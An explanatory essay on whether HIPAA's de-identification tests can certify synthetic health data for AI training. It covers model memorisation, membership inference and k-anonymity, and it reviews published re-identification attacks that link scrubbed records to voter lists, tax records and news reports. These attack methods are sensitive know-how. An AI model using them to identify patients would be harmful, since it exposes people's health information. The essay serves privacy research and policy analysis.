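# HIPAA de-identification tests as certificates for synthetic AI training data

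## What are de-identified data, synthetic data and memorisation?

De-identified data are records about people that are no longer linked to those people. In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restrict what health plans, most healthcare providers and their contractors may do with protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information they hold. These restrictions do not apply to data that count as de-identified. A hospital can de-identify data by Safe Harbor, which mainly requires removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, or by Expert Determination, in which a qualified person finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small. Passing either test works as a kind of certificate, though no certificate is issued under HIPAA.

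Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's glossary describes them as "intended to mimic the properties and relationships seen in real patient data" (quoted in Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie, 2025, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*). Researchers want them because real patient data are hard to get and risky to share, and AI developers want them because models need a great deal of training material. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues point out that no US policy or authority deals specifically with whether a synthetic dataset is safe to use. HIPAA's two tests are a natural choice because they already exist.

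Synthetic health data usually come from a model trained on real patients' records. Besides learning general patterns, the model may retain details of particular patients, which is called memorisation. It can then include those details in synthetic data that are supposed to describe no real person.

### Quasi-identifiers and re-identification

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 admissions and wants to make synthetic data from them. One admission belongs to a 47-year-old man with a rare metabolic disorder who had a heart transplant in 2023. The first three digits of his ZIP code are known. The hospital deletes his name, phone number and record number.

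Plenty of men are 47, and plenty of people live in the ZIP area. But the number of 47-year-old men in that area with this disorder and a 2023 transplant is probably one. Details of this sort are quasi-identifiers: each is harmless alone, and together they pick somebody out. In a small town, "the red-haired dentist with the three-legged dog" works as well as a name. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives a clinical case from children's cancer care, where a named specialty facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can jointly point to one child after the standard identifiers have gone. (Safe Harbor does strike out full dates. It leaves the year, which is all that the transplant patient's record needs.)

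Re-identification means linking a nameless record back to the person it describes, and it nearly always takes a second source of information. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a table of medical test results that has no names but still shows the room and time of each visit. Anyone who finds another list with rooms, times and names can join the two. For the transplant patient, the second list could be a fundraising page for his operation that gives his name, age and town. Garfinkel and colleagues avoid the word "anonymised" because a hospital cannot know whether such a list exists. Reitinger's *Synthetic Data* describes how Latanya Sweeney found a Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a supposedly anonymous release in 1997.

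### Three things that go by the name of synthetic data

Lawyers and computer scientists classify synthetic data in several ways. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025) divide it into transformed, augmented and simulated data, according to the assumptions about the world used to make it. They also warn that people overstate the distinction between "real" and synthetic data, because regulators should focus on the risk a dataset creates. For privacy, the useful question is whether any real person's record was used to make the dataset.

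*Sampled records* come from a generator, a model trained on real people's records (the source records). Training adjusts the generator's internal numbers until they capture patterns in the source records, such as which diagnoses occur together and at what ages. The generator then produces new rows that follow those patterns. Reitinger compares this to a jigsaw whose pieces still fit together in the same way but now make a different picture. Garfinkel and colleagues call a dataset fully synthetic when no row corresponds one-to-one to an original row, and partially synthetic when only some cells of real records have been replaced. They warn that even when the data is fully synthetic, both the generator and its output "may leak personal information that is potentially re-identifiable".

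*Rewritten text* is a real document that a language model has put into other words. This is now a common way to make training data for language models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens (word fragments), of which about 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) applied the method to 4.6 million hospital notes from the MIMIC databases, whose curators had already de-identified them. Three fairly small open models turned 1.4 billion words of notes into a corpus of 9.1 billion.

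A rewritten note can carry a person's details without any memorisation, because the source document is in the model's input. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave a language model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere and told it to repeat them, which it did equally well for both sets. Copying of this kind isn't evidence that a model has memorised anything, but it can still expose the patient. If a discharge note mentions a metabolic disorder and a 2023 heart transplant, a paraphrase has to keep both to be a good one.

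Some methods fall between rewriting and invention. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding Using Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Clinical* (2026) reduced real clinical documents to abstract descriptions of structure and style, leaving out patient-specific details. A language model then wrote new notes from a description and a set of diagnosis codes that started from a randomly chosen code. How much patient information could reach the new notes depends on how abstract the descriptions actually are.

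*Simulations* need no individual's record. The best-known health example is Synthea, which the MITRE Corporation developed. As *PySynthea* (2026) explains, Synthea represents each disease as a set of states with rules for moving between them. At each time step, the program draws an imaginary patient's next state at random according to these rules and records any resulting event. Demographics come from the census and children's growth from published charts. A language model can write the clinical notes. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes 70 invented patients with 20 to 50 notes each, written around simulated hospital stays.

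A simulation cannot reproduce the transplant patient's record if that record was not used to build it. Garfinkel and colleagues make the same point about realistic test data, which cannot compromise confidential records unless the test data were developed from those records or from a model of them. *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data From Real-World Population* (2025), which derives Synthea rules from real cancer data, warns that the data used to make the rules must themselves meet privacy standards. A rule for a rare metabolic disorder based on two or three cases at one hospital would effectively describe those patients. A language model that writes notes "from scratch" also has its own training data, which may include patient records. Apart from these exceptions, only sampled records and rewritten text can carry a real person's record, and of the two, only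 sampled records raise the problem of memorisation.

### From the hospital to the downstream model

Four objects form a chain: the source records, the generator, the synthetic dataset, and a downstream model later trained on that dataset. Each can end up in a different place.

The hospital holds the source records, and HIPAA applies to them in full. Leaks here happen in ordinary ways, such as when a laptop is stolen or an employee snoops, and they expose the man's actual chart.

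The hospital or a contractor trains the generator. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes a change in what happens next. Between about 2018 and 2022, a company would typically make one dataset and then discard the generator. Newer products keep the generator running, and customers can query it, draw as many datasets as they like, and ask for records of a particular type. This matters a great deal for the transplant patient, because a customer who requests only middle-aged transplant recipients gets far more synthetic records similar to his than someone with a single fixed file. Security researchers say that an outsider who can only send queries has black-box access. An outsider who also has the generator's internal numbers has white-box access and can do more with it.

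The generator could leak whatever it has memorised, meaning specific training material rather than the general patterns it has learned. Cooper and colleagues say a language model has memorised a training passage when it gives that passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that information about the passage is encoded in the model. Extraction is the narrower term for getting the model to output memorised material, exactly or nearly, for example by prompting it with the opening words. A model can encode a passage that no prompt reliably makes it output, so a failed attempt at extraction does not show that the passage wasn't memorised.

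A match with the training data doesn't always mean that a model memorised it, because some text is predictable. On Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that one model correctly completed ten-token endings from articles outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from articles inside it. Similarly, if a generator produces a 47-year-old man with high blood pressure, that isn't evidence of memorisation, because thousands of such men exist. If it produces a 47-year-old man with the rare disorder, the 2023 transplant and the right ZIP area, coincidence is hard to believe, but a careful evaluator would still check how often a generator trained without his record produces the same combination.

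The synthetic dataset goes to outside researchers, to an AI developer, or onto the open web. The simplest way it can leak personal details is by copying them from the source records. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested this by planting five strings of personal details (names, addresses, dates of birth and so on) in the training notes, each repeated 100 times. Without formal privacy protection, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. Few real patients appear 100 times in identical words, so we can learn little from this result about how often real people's details are copied, but it does show that copying can happen.

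Other leaks involve no copy. Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. A teacher makes a similar inference when a pupil answers one exam question so fast that the teacher concludes the pupil had seen it before. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data already reveals the diagnosis. How much membership reveals about the transplant patient depends on the dataset. Learning that he is among 10,000 general admissions reveals only that he was in hospital, which his friends already know. If the hospital had trained the generator only on people with metabolic disorders, the same inference would reveal his illness.

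Attribute inference uses known facts about a person, together with the model or its output, to work out another fact. The transplant patient's employer, for example, may know his age, home area and operation, and could try to infer his disorder from the synthetic data. Such an inference is a breach if it is more accurate because the person's own record was in the data. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of a study which finds that Vermonters overwhelmingly drive four-wheel-drive vehicles. A reader may then guess what a particular Vermonter drives, but this is not a breach because the guess would be the same whether or not that person took part.

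The chain ends with the downstream model, which its developer holds. If the developer offers it to the public, anyone can query it. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) surveys work that follows a similar route with text, from clinical source through generated communication to a healthcare model.

A complete chain from real patient histories to a model trained on synthetic ones already exists in Britain, where HIPAA does not apply. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator called Delphi-2M, trained on the medical histories of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research cohort. The researchers sampled artificial life histories from it, starting at birth, and trained a second model on those histories alone. When they tested it on real people,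 the second model predicted diseases with an average score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model scored only 0.03 higher. Much of the information in the source records can therefore pass through synthetic data to a new model, which is why people want synthetic data.

A separate question is whether anything about individual volunteers passed down with it. Shmatko and colleagues checked that the artificial histories were no more similar to the training volunteers' histories than the histories of held-out volunteers were. Like a HIPAA test, this is a check on the dataset. Ganev and De Cristofaro, writing mainly about European law, complain that regulators, researchers and vendors mostly judge anonymity one dataset at a time and overlook the model behind it. The hospital's file involves two models, the generator that produced it and whatever an AI developer later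 trains on it, and the worry about the transplant patient concerns what those models retain. If the file passes Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, how much can anyone infer from that about either model?

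## What do the two HIPAA tests require?

Each test requires a hospital to check certain facts about a dataset and lets it ignore others. The standard is in sections 164.514(a) to (c) of title 45 of the federal regulations. The wording here comes from the government's online edition, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, as of July 2026. The official interpretation is *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces HIPAA's Privacy Rule. HHS still publishes the guidance and last reviewed it in February 2025.

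Under paragraph (a), health information is de-identified if it does not identify anyone and the hospital has no reasonable basis to believe that somebody could use it to identify someone. Paragraph (b) gives the only two ways a hospital can determine that its data meets this standard, Expert Determination and Safe Harbor, and either one is enough. Paragraph (c) covers codes that let a hospital re-identify its own patients.

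### Safe Harbor's list

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The regulation labels the 18 kinds A to R, and they fall roughly into seven groups.

| Group | What the hospital removes |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
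| Place | Every geographic unit smaller than a state, except some three-digit ZIP codes |
| Time | Every part of a date except the year; ages over 89 |
| Reference numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
| Belongings and online traces | Vehicle identifiers, including number plates; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
| The body | Fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs and similar images |
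| Anything else (item R) | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

With a well-labelled table, most of this means deleting columns. Parts of identifiers must be removed too. HHS says a dataset fails the test if it contains patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. Doctors' names can stay, because the list covers only patients and their relatives, employers and household members.

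Place and time take more work because the hospital may keep part of each. The first three digits of a five-digit ZIP code cover a wider area than the full code. The hospital may keep those three digits if the ZIP codes that begin with them have more than 20,000 residents in total, according to current census data. Otherwise, it must replace them with 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that don't meet this threshold, based on the 2000 census, and tells hospitals to use newer figures where they exist.

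The hospital must remove every part of a date except the year. An admission date of 1 January 2009 becomes "2009", and the same rule applies to dates of birth, death, discharge and laboratory tests. Ages above 89 go into a single category of 90 or older, and the hospital must also remove any year that would reveal such an age. In an example from HHS, a patient born in 1910 is treated in 2010. The hospital should report the year of birth as "on or before 1920", because the exact year would show that the patient was about 100.

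The transplant patient's record still has every detail that singled him out after items A to Q are removed, because those items include no diagnoses, operations, drugs or test results. Safe Harbor can protect him only through item R or the separate condition about what the hospital knows.

### Item R and actual knowledge

HHS explains item R under three headings: numbers, codes and characteristics. A patient's record number in a clinical trial is an example of an identifying number. Codes are more technical. Suppose a hospital replaces each Social Security number with a hash, a scrambled string that always comes out the same for the same input. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a recipient could hash all of them and look up the matches. HHS therefore counts a hash made without a secret key as an identifier, and says that a hospital using Safe Harbor should generally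 remove any code derived from patient information. (An expert may approve hashed codes under the other method, provided that nobody discloses the keys.)

Paragraph (c) makes one exception, which lets the hospital give each record its own code so that it can trace the patient later. The hospital must not derive the code from information about the patient, use it for anything else, or reveal how the tracing works. For example, it could assign each record a random number and keep the lookup table locked away.

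The third heading, characteristics, might cover the transplant patient. HHS defines an identifying characteristic as anything that "distinguishes an individual and allows for identification", and its example is a record that lists the patient's job as current president of the state university. Taken literally, the definition covers a combination of age, place, disorder and operation that only one man has. But to apply it that way, a hospital would have to check every record against the surrounding population for rare combinations. That would take an expert, and HHS describes Safe Harbor as the simple method. HHS's example is also a single conspicuous fact, and HHS discusses rare clinical events under actual knowledge instead. A hospital lawyer could reasonably conclude that item R does not oblige anyone to look for combinations.

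The actual knowledge condition applies after the hospital has removed everything on the list. The hospital must not actually know that somebody could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. HHS reads this as "clear and direct knowledge" and describes four cases in which a hospital would fail:

- It knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
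- It knows that the recipient, one of its own employees, has a relative in the data and would recognise the relative's series of operations.
- It knows that the press reported on a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once.
- Somebody has told it that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

In each case the hospital already knows the fact that makes identification possible. HHS says of the first three that the hospital "must have concluded" that identification was possible, so it can't pass the test by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. But it has no duty to look for such facts. The transplant patient's record fails if the hospital's press office has shared his fundraising page, but passes if nobody at the hospital has seen the page, even though anyone who finds it can identify him just as easily.

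HHS says a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read published research showing how to re-identify health records. Knowing that a method exists is different from knowing that someone will use it on this dataset, and HHS does not expect hospitals to presume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. This position is practical, because otherwise a single published attack could disqualify Safe Harbor data across the country. But it also means that Safe Harbor does not get stricter as attacks improve, and a file that passes today would still pass after a much better technique appeared.

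### Free text

Doctors write much of a medical record as prose, in discharge summaries and progress notes, which is the material language model developers would most want. HHS applies the same list of identifiers to prose as to tables. The hospital must remove each one wherever it occurs, "if it is recognizable as an identifier".

That condition affects what a hospital must remove. In HHS's first example, a note mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, and the hospital must remove that detail. In the second, the intake notes contain the words "Newark, NJ" without context. The words might refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or the site of a car accident, so HHS allows the hospital to keep them. It can also be hard to tell whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio.

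Everything else in a note falls under Safe Harbor's actual knowledge condition. HHS acknowledges that a doctor's account of a patient's history and way of life may provide enough context to identify the patient, but the hospital must address such details only if it actually knows they could do so. Someone will have read the notes in a small set, but software removes the identifiers when there are millions, and it is hard to see how a hospital could have clear and direct knowledge about a paragraph that no employee has read since the patient was discharged.

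### Expert Determination, phrase by phrase

Almost every part of the second method requires an expert's judgment. A suitably qualified person must use accepted statistical and scientific methods to determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone the information describes, either from the information alone or by combining it with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify this conclusion.

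The hospital picks the expert, who under the regulation must have appropriate knowledge and experience of making information non-identifiable. No degree or licence makes someone a qualified expert. HHS says that experts may come from statistics, mathematics or other sciences, and that in an investigation OCR would look at their training and their actual experience of de-identifying health data.

Neither the regulation nor the guidance gives a number for a "very small" risk. HHS explains that the risk depends on the setting as well as the data, so a level that is acceptable for a dataset in one environment may be wrong for the same dataset in another. The expert therefore sets the threshold and measures the risk against it. Two competent experts could agree on the probability that someone would identify a patient from the same file and still disagree about whether the file passes.

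The expert has to consider whether the data could identify someone, either alone or with reasonably available information such as public registers, earlier releases from the same hospital and other public datasets. Cost affects what counts as reasonably available. According to HHS, the voter register is free in North Carolina and costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert may consider the same data riskier in North Carolina.

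The expert judges the risk from an *anticipated recipient*, meaning the people the hospital expects to receive the data. The same file poses different risks when it goes to one university research group and when it is posted on the open web. An expert may also approve two versions of one dataset, for instance one with detailed locations and five-year age bands and another with vague locations and exact ages, after making sure that nobody can join them together. The version with detailed locations could never pass Safe Harbor, and this flexibility is a large part of the method's appeal. However, the rule's wording covers only the anticipated recipient, not anyone who later receives something the recipient has made from the data.

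The hospital must be able to show OCR the expert's analysis on request, but the regulation does not require it to publish the analysis or give it to the recipient. An AI company that buys a certified file may therefore know only that an expert approved it.

HHS does not prescribe a method either, but it describes a common sequence. The expert assesses the risk, advises the hospital on how to reduce it, applies the changes the hospital accepts, and then assesses the result, sometimes repeating these steps several times. The hospital wants to keep as much detail as possible, and HHS expects experts to balance risk against usefulness when they choose a technique. But data that carries more than a very small risk fails the test, even if it is the only version researchers would want.

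The law sets no expiry date for an expert's determination, but some experts add one because computers get faster and new public datasets appear. In these time-limited certifications, the expert estimates how quickly such things will change and sets a period for which the data should remain reasonably protected. HHS explains that when the period ends, the hospital needs an expert to look again before it sends more data, as with a monthly feed to the same recipient. HHS adds that the end of the period does not mean that data already released have become identifiable. This is sensible for the feed, but nobody has to reassess the copies that recipients already hold.

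### How an expert judges the risk

HHS gives experts three properties to consider for each detail in a record. *Replicability* is how consistently the detail stays the same for a person. A birth date never changes, while a blood glucose reading varies from test to test. *Availability* is whether an outside source links the detail to a name, and who can access that source. Birth, death and marriage registers are often public, but laboratory reports rarely leave the healthcare system. *Distinguishability* is how far the detail, alone or combined with others, sets a person apart. The risk of re-identification is greatest when all three are high.

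On distinguishability, HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over 50%. In a country of 340 million people, that is about 136,000 people compared with over 170 million. Safe Harbor leaves the first set of details in a record and removes the extra detail in the second, so the comparison shows how much its ZIP and date rules reduce uniqueness. But the lower figure covers only those three details. A hospital record also contains diagnoses and operations, and each one that an outsider could learn about makes a unique match more likely.

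A unique record exposes someone only if an attacker also has a second source with names and a way to match the two. HHS illustrates this with a hospital table and a voter register that both list age or birth date, sex and ZIP code. The attacker can match most of the patients, but not the youngest, who is too young to vote and so isn't on the register.

An expert also has to distinguish between people who are unique in the dataset and people who are unique in the population. Suppose a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a certain area, but five 25-year-old men live there. He is unique in the data but not in the population, so an attacker with a list of all five residents can only guess which of them is the patient. If the expert has no population figures, HHS suggests assuming that he is the only one, and the expert in its hypothetical example recommends deleting the record. This errs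 on the side of privacy but loses a record that was probably safe.

The transplant patient's replicability is high because his disorder and his transplant will be true of him for life. His distinguishability is very high because he is probably the only such man in the area. His risk of being identified therefore depends on availability. HHS treats clinical details as lower-risk features in general, because few people have access to sources that link them to names. That rule is reasonable for blood pressure but wrong for a man whose friends have raised money online for his operation, and an expert who relied on it would miss him. A careful expert would ask which conditions and procedures people tend to publicise, which the regulation allows but does not require.

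### Reducing the risk: k-anonymity

When the risk is too high, the expert changes the data. HHS describes three types of technique for this. Suppression deletes a value, a column or a whole record. Generalisation makes a value less precise, such as by replacing an age with an age band. Perturbation replaces a value with a nearby one, so a patient of 15 might appear as 16.

HHS uses a standard called k-anonymity to show how suppression and generalisation work together. The expert first decides which quasi-identifiers a recipient could plausibly use. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records, so with k = 2, every record matches at least one other on those quasi-identifiers. HHS's example has four invented patients, and the quasi-identifiers are age, sex and ZIP code.

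| Diagnosis | Original age, sex and ZIP code | Released age, sex and ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15, male, 00000 | Under 30, blank, 0000* |
| Influenza | 21, female, 00001 | Under 30, blank, 0000* |
| Broken arm | 36, male, 10000 | Over 30, blank, 1000* |
| Acid reflux | 91, female, 10001 | Over 30, blank, 1000* |

Before the change, each patient had a unique combination of values. Afterwards, the first two rows match each other, and so do the last two. Someone who knows that a 21-year-old woman from ZIP code 00001 is in the table can narrow her down to two rows and has an even chance of picking the right one. To get this protection, the hospital gave up the data on every patient's sex.

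Even in these four rows, the protection has limits. If both of the younger patients had diabetes, the woman's neighbour would learn her diagnosis without knowing which row was hers. The choice of quasi-identifiers matters even more. If the expert counts only age, sex and ZIP code, the transplant patient's record can pass unchanged as long as the data include another 47-year-old man from the same area. If the expert also counts the disorder and the transplant, nobody matches him, and the hospital would have to make his record much vaguer, perhaps "organ transplant, aged 40 to 60", or leave him out.

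HHS stresses that k = 2 is only an illustration and that OCR sets no universal value for k. Experts don't have to use k-anonymity, but those who do choose k to suit the anticipated recipient.

### What changes when data pass

Once a file has passed either test, it stops being PHI. Section 164.502(d), as reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, exempts de-identified information from the Privacy Rule's requirements. The same section lets a hospital use PHI to create de-identified information, or pass PHI to a contractor for that purpose, whether or not the hospital plans to use the result itself. HHS says that a contractor that already holds a hospital's records may de-identify them on the hospital's behalf only if its agreement with the hospital authorises this.

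HHS says that data properly de-identified by either method retain some risk of identification, and that "although the risk is very small, it is not zero". Under Expert Determination, an expert has estimated that risk for the specific file. Safe Harbor requires no such estimate, so "very small" is a judgement about the method in general. The legal result is the same under both methods. Data that pass either test are no longer regulated by the Privacy Rule at all, while data that pass neither remain fully regulated.

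Whether HIPAA applies also depends on who holds the data. The law binds health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that handle certain standard transactions electronically. It also binds their business associates, the contractors that work with PHI for them. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center points out that HIPAA protects a pharmacy's list of a customer's prescriptions but not the same list in a discount app. The discount service GoodRx, to which HIPAA had never applied, shared users' health information with Facebook and Google after promising not to, and the Federal Trade Commission fined it $1.5 million in 2023 under consumer protection law.

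HIPAA therefore does not cover an AI company that receives a de-identified file, for two separate reasons. The file is not PHI, and the company is not one of the organisations that HIPAA binds. (A company that handles identifiable records as a hospital's contractor is a business associate, and HIPAA does bind it for that work.) HIPAA does not stop an AI company that only receives the de-identified file from combining it with other data, training a model on it or selling it. If a hospital or its contractor identifies someone in a de-identified file, HHS says that the person's record becomes PHI again. If the AI company did the same thing, HIPAA would still not bind it, though consumer protection law, state law or a contract might stop it.

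HHS says that a hospital may ask the recipient of de-identified data to sign a data use agreement, including a promise not to re-identify anyone, but neither method requires one. The regulation is stricter about limited data sets, which are only partly de-identified. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers but may keep towns, full ZIP codes and exact dates. Under the regulation (eCFR), the data remain PHI, the hospital may share them only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and the recipient must agree in writing not to identify or contact the patients. An AI company may therefore receive a Safe Harbor file without making the binding promise that a university researcher must make to receive a limited data set.

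A U.S. Senate bill, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, could close this gap. As introduced in November 2025, it would require HHS to write new de-identification standards at least as strict as the present ones. Data passed to another organisation would count as de-identified only if the recipient agreed in writing not to re-identify them and to demand the same promise from any later recipient. The Senate health committee approved the bill, with a replacement text, by 22 votes to 0 in July 2026. IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a bill tracker, shows it on the Senate calendar since 4 August, but it has not become law. Separately, HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, HHS intends the changes to make it easier for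 providers to coordinate care and for patients to get their own records.

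## How well do the tests protect real records?

Real records that pass a HIPAA test still carry some risk of re-identification, and synthetic data should be compared against that risk. A synthetic file that exposes a few patients is still an improvement if a Safe Harbor file would expose more. Researchers have tried to measure the risk in real records since the 1990s. In their attacks on data that met Safe Harbor, success rates range from 1 person in 7,500 to 1 in 4. The rates vary largely because the researchers gave the attacker different amounts of information.

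### The governor's hospital stay

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) re-examines the case of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a college graduation in May 1996 and spent a night in hospital. A state insurance agency had released claims data to researchers without names, and Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, looked for Weld's record in it. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. The list included names, and both it and the claims data gave birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Six people shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

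The voter list alone did not make the match certain. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, points out that it had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so another man with the same birth date could have lived nearby without registering to vote. Using census counts, he calculates a 62% chance that Weld was the only such man in his ZIP area. News coverage removed the doubt, because reporters had published the date Weld entered the hospital, the tests he had and his diagnosis of influenza, which anyone could compare with the claims record.

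The case influenced HIPAA's rules, and Safe Harbor's limits on dates and ZIP codes would have prevented the match with the voter list. *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016) lists three estimates of the share of Americans who could be identified from the full details: 87%, 63% and 28%.

Safe Harbor would have given much less protection against someone matching the record to newspaper reports, since it leaves in the tests and the diagnosis. Only the actual knowledge condition would have protected Weld, because the agency could hardly have denied knowing about his collapse.

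### Attacks on data that met Safe Harbor

Sweeney's 0.04% estimate for the details that Safe Harbor allows is a national average, calculated from the 1990 census. In *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (2010), Benitez and Malin made a similar estimate for each state. They imagined a Safe Harbor dataset that gave year of birth, sex and race, and an attacker who had the same details, with names, for everyone in the state. Depending on the state, between 0.01% and 0.25% of residents were unique. In a limited data set, which may also give the county and full birth date, the range was 10% to 60%.

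Benitez and Malin then considered a more realistic attacker who had only the state's voter list. They asked election offices what each list contained and what it cost. For a dataset covering everyone in the state, they expected 1,431 correct matches in North Carolina, where the list was free, and one in West Virginia, where it cost $17,000. A national rule therefore protects patients unequally, and Benitez and Malin argue that organisations should estimate the risk locally before sharing data.

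These figures are calculated from census tables. At about the same time, HHS commissioned an actual attack, described in *De-Identification and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* (Garfinkel, 2016). The testers had 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients, of whom 216 had a unique combination of sex, age and three-digit ZIP code. In 30,000 records from a marketing company, 84 people were unique on the same details, and 20 of them matched a patient. The testers then checked surnames, addresses and phone numbers, and found that only two of the matches were correct.

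Two in 15,000 is a very low rate, 0.013%. The attacker would also have been wrong 18 times out of 20, with no easy way to tell which two names were correct. But 30,000 marketing records is a small list. Garfinkel warns that re-identification gets easier as more data become available to match against, and gives the hypothetical example of a company with 300 million records.

The federal test carries a lot of weight because there was little other evidence. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks on data of all kinds. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of records, and 34% in the attacks on health data, though the margin of error for health data ran from 0 to 74%. Twelve of the 14 attacks used data that fell short of existing de-identification standards. The federal test was the only attack on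 health data that met the HIPAA standard. El Emam and colleagues conclude that the high average is weak evidence about proper de-identification, and one low result can't settle the question either. They add that both failed attacks and embarrassingly successful ones may go unpublished.

Rubinstein (2016) describes two camps in the debate over such results. "Pragmatists" think attackers have trouble getting the outside information they need, so they trust the low measured rates. "Formalists" want a mathematical definition of privacy and an explicit model of the attacker. The federal test is good evidence about an attacker with a marketing list, but the pragmatists' case depends on whether attackers have better information than that.

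### Attackers with better information

Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, point out that the 0.013% and 0.04% figures both rest on demographic details alone. They tried an attack that used more information, on data from a study of air and dust in 50 Californian homes whose researchers wanted to share the results. HIPAA didn't apply to the study, but the team redacted the records to Safe Harbor's standard. Then one group from the team, which knew the participants' names, kept them from a second group that tried to discover them.

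The attackers first used published pollution measurements to work out which community each record came from. They then compared the number of rooms and the floor area of each home with property tax records, which cost $35 for one housing cooperative. Finally, they used a commercial data broker to find out who had lived at the matching addresses. They correctly named 8 of the 32 participants in the cooperative. When the data gave birth years only in ranges of a decade or more, they named one.

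This was a favourable case for the attackers. They had narrowed the search to 450 homes before they began matching people, and they could use the number of bathrooms in a home, which hospitals don't usually record. But the result shows that Safe Harbor's low re-identification rates hold only if the attacker can't match the other columns, and the rule leaves most of those columns unchanged.

A newspaper may be the equivalent of the tax register for hospital records. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney compared news stories about hospital visits with discharge records that Washington State shared without names. She matched 35 of the 81 people in the stories, or 43%. The state's records gave more detail than Safe Harbor allows, but Harvard University's *Study finds HIPAA protected data still at risks* reports that a follow-up, *Risks to Patient Privacy*, still re-identified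 patients in Maine and Vermont after their records were redacted to Safe Harbor's rules. The 43% rate doesn't measure the average patient's risk, because it covers only people whose hospital visits had already made the news, but it does apply to somebody like the transplant patient with his fundraising page.

An attacker may also know a lot of ordinary facts about someone. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates how likely a combination of such facts is to be unique. If each person in a population of *n* has a probability *p* of having a certain combination, and one person has it, the chance that nobody else does is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). In a state of 7 million people, someone with a 1-in-10-million combination has about a 50% chance of being the only one. Adding a detail that only one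 person in ten shares raises that chance to 93%.

The hard part is estimating *p* for combinations so rare that a sample may contain no example. Rocher and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this from as little as 1% of a population. Of the people in US census data whom the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. It estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique, close to Barth-Jones's 62%, and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. The second figure is higher because a guess between two matching men is still right half the time. If the data had also shown that Weld had five children, the 77% would have risen to 99.8%. With 15 demographic details, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

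This weakens Barth-Jones's argument that an incomplete voter list leaves the attacker in doubt, since an attacker can calculate how likely each match is to be correct and pursue only the likeliest ones. But Rocher and colleagues did not attack a Safe Harbor file, and some of the details they used, such as full birth dates, would not be in one. The attacker also needs a source that links all 15 details to a name. A long hospital record contains at least 15 facts about a patient, but outsiders seldom know more than a few of them.

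### Language models and scrubbed notes

The attacks described so far match columns in tables. Doctors' notes have no columns, so an attacker once had to read them one at a time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do this instead in *Paradox of De-identification*. Their example is a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Even after software deletes her birth date and ZIP code, a reader can tell that she is a woman and guess that she lives in a wealthy area. A model can learn many weaker clues of this kind.

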